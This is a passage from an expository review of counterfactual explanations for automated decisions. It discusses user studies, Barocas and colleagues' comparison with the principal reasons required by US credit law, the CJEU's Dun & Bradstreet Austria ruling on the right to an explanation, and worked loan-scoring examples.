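In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, one of several that Delaney and colleagues review, participants used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on their insulin. Participants who saw counterfactual explanations were no better at predicting the right answer in new cases than those who saw no explanation, and they followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues found a benefit with a simulated app that gives advice about drinking and driving. After training with counterfactual explanations, participants were better at predicting the app's decisions in new cases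 than those who had received causal explanations or none.

Neither study compared small changes with large ones, so they concern counterfactual explanations in general. Förster and colleagues came closer by asking people to rate counterfactuals from different methods. Participants found those from Wachter and colleagues' gradient search less realistic, less typical and less suitable than those from a rival method. In the feeding game, players did better with the closest counterfactuals than with the realistic ones, but rated the two about the same. A designer who relied only on ratings might therefore reject the explanations that people learn most from.

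The more recent studies described earlier have not settled whether minimal changes help readers. The studies of loan applications and of iFlip's news edits recorded people's preferences and ratings rather than their predictions. The experiment on language models' free-text explanations measured prediction, but it used other language models in place of human readers, and an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

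### Contesting a decision

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what counted against them, and the smallest change that would reverse the decision may not reveal this. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the explanations that US credit laws require. Under those laws, a lender that refuses an applicant must give its principal reasons, in practice no more than four.

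Official guidance suggests that lenders can find these reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Both methods identify the applicant's greatest weaknesses, whereas a closest counterfactual shows the smallest change that would cross the decision boundary.

Suppose a lender gives points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 60.

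| | Income | Time in job | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 25 | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| Average for people who just passed | 20 | 15 | 26 | 61 |

The principal reason for the refusal is payment history, the only factor on which the applicant is below average. But if the closest change that would reverse the refusal is £5,000 of extra income, which would add five points, the counterfactual mentions only income, on which she is already above average. If the lender has recorded someone else's missed payments against her name, she would find the mistake by following up the principal reason but not the counterfactual.

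According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are used to justify a decision, while counterfactuals are used to advise people about the next one. Principal reasons can also be vague. A lender may list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short, whereas a counterfactual includes how much would have to change.

European law now gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the assessment worked, the firm said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it provided suggested that she was in fact creditworthy.

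The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The judges added that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

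This passage is favourable to counterfactual explanations, but it presents them as one possibility and leaves the decision to the national court. It doesn't mention the smallest change. The judgment also requires the explanation to make clear which of a person's data the system used. A single counterfactual may fail to do this, as in the earlier example of a lender whose income threshold depended on race. A set of counterfactuals, or one counterfactual with a list of the data used, would come closer.

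According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision, which are two of the three aims. The judgment likewise gives the main purpose of the right as allowing people to express their view and contest the decision. It does not require advice on how to obtain a different decision.

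### Turning a small change into a different decision

A change that is small in the data may be difficult or impossible for a person to make. Earlier sections described ways to account for effort and exclude impossible changes. Barocas and colleagues identify a problem that remains even when every suggested change is possible. A counterfactual specifies a change to a feature, but a person has to make that change through an action, which can change several features at once.

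Their example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose it adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice the number of years in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 46. The counterfactual explanation is that an income of £44,000 would have been enough. The table shows what happens if she changes jobs or waits for a pay rise.

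| Situation | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £40,000 | 3 | 46 | refused |
| Counterfactual | £44,000 | 3 | 50 | approved |
| Moves to a better-paid job | £46,000 | 0 | 46 | refused |
| Stays a year and gets a small rise | £42,000 | 4 | 50 | approved |

According to the counterfactual, a loan applicant with three years in her job would be approved if she earned £4,000 more. This is true of the model because the counterfactual holds her time in the job fixed, but she could only apply with that income and exactly three years in the job if her employer gave her an immediate rise. If she changes jobs, the lender still refuses her even though she earns more than the suggested income, while if she stays, she needs only half the suggested rise.

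Time also affects which change is easiest. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could obtain credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If earning the raise would take six months of exhausting work, the extra effort is pointless because staying in the job for that time would be enough. Someone who needs the loan immediately and can move to a better-paid job may find income more useful to hear about, provided the move doesn't count against them. The distance between the original and changed records is the same for both people, so it can't be used to tell which change suits each person.

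None of these difficulties arose in the feeding game. Players could add or remove any leaf immediately, without penalty and without affecting the other plants. The results show that people can use close counterfactuals when, unlike loan applicants, they control every feature directly.

A lender could try to choose the most practical change for each applicant, but Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender would then have to decide what is best for her. To decide well, it would have to learn about her job, her family and her plans, so trying to respect her choices would mean intruding further into her life. It could instead offer many different counterfactuals and let her choose, but each additional one reveals more about the model, and a lender that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to stop after one or two.
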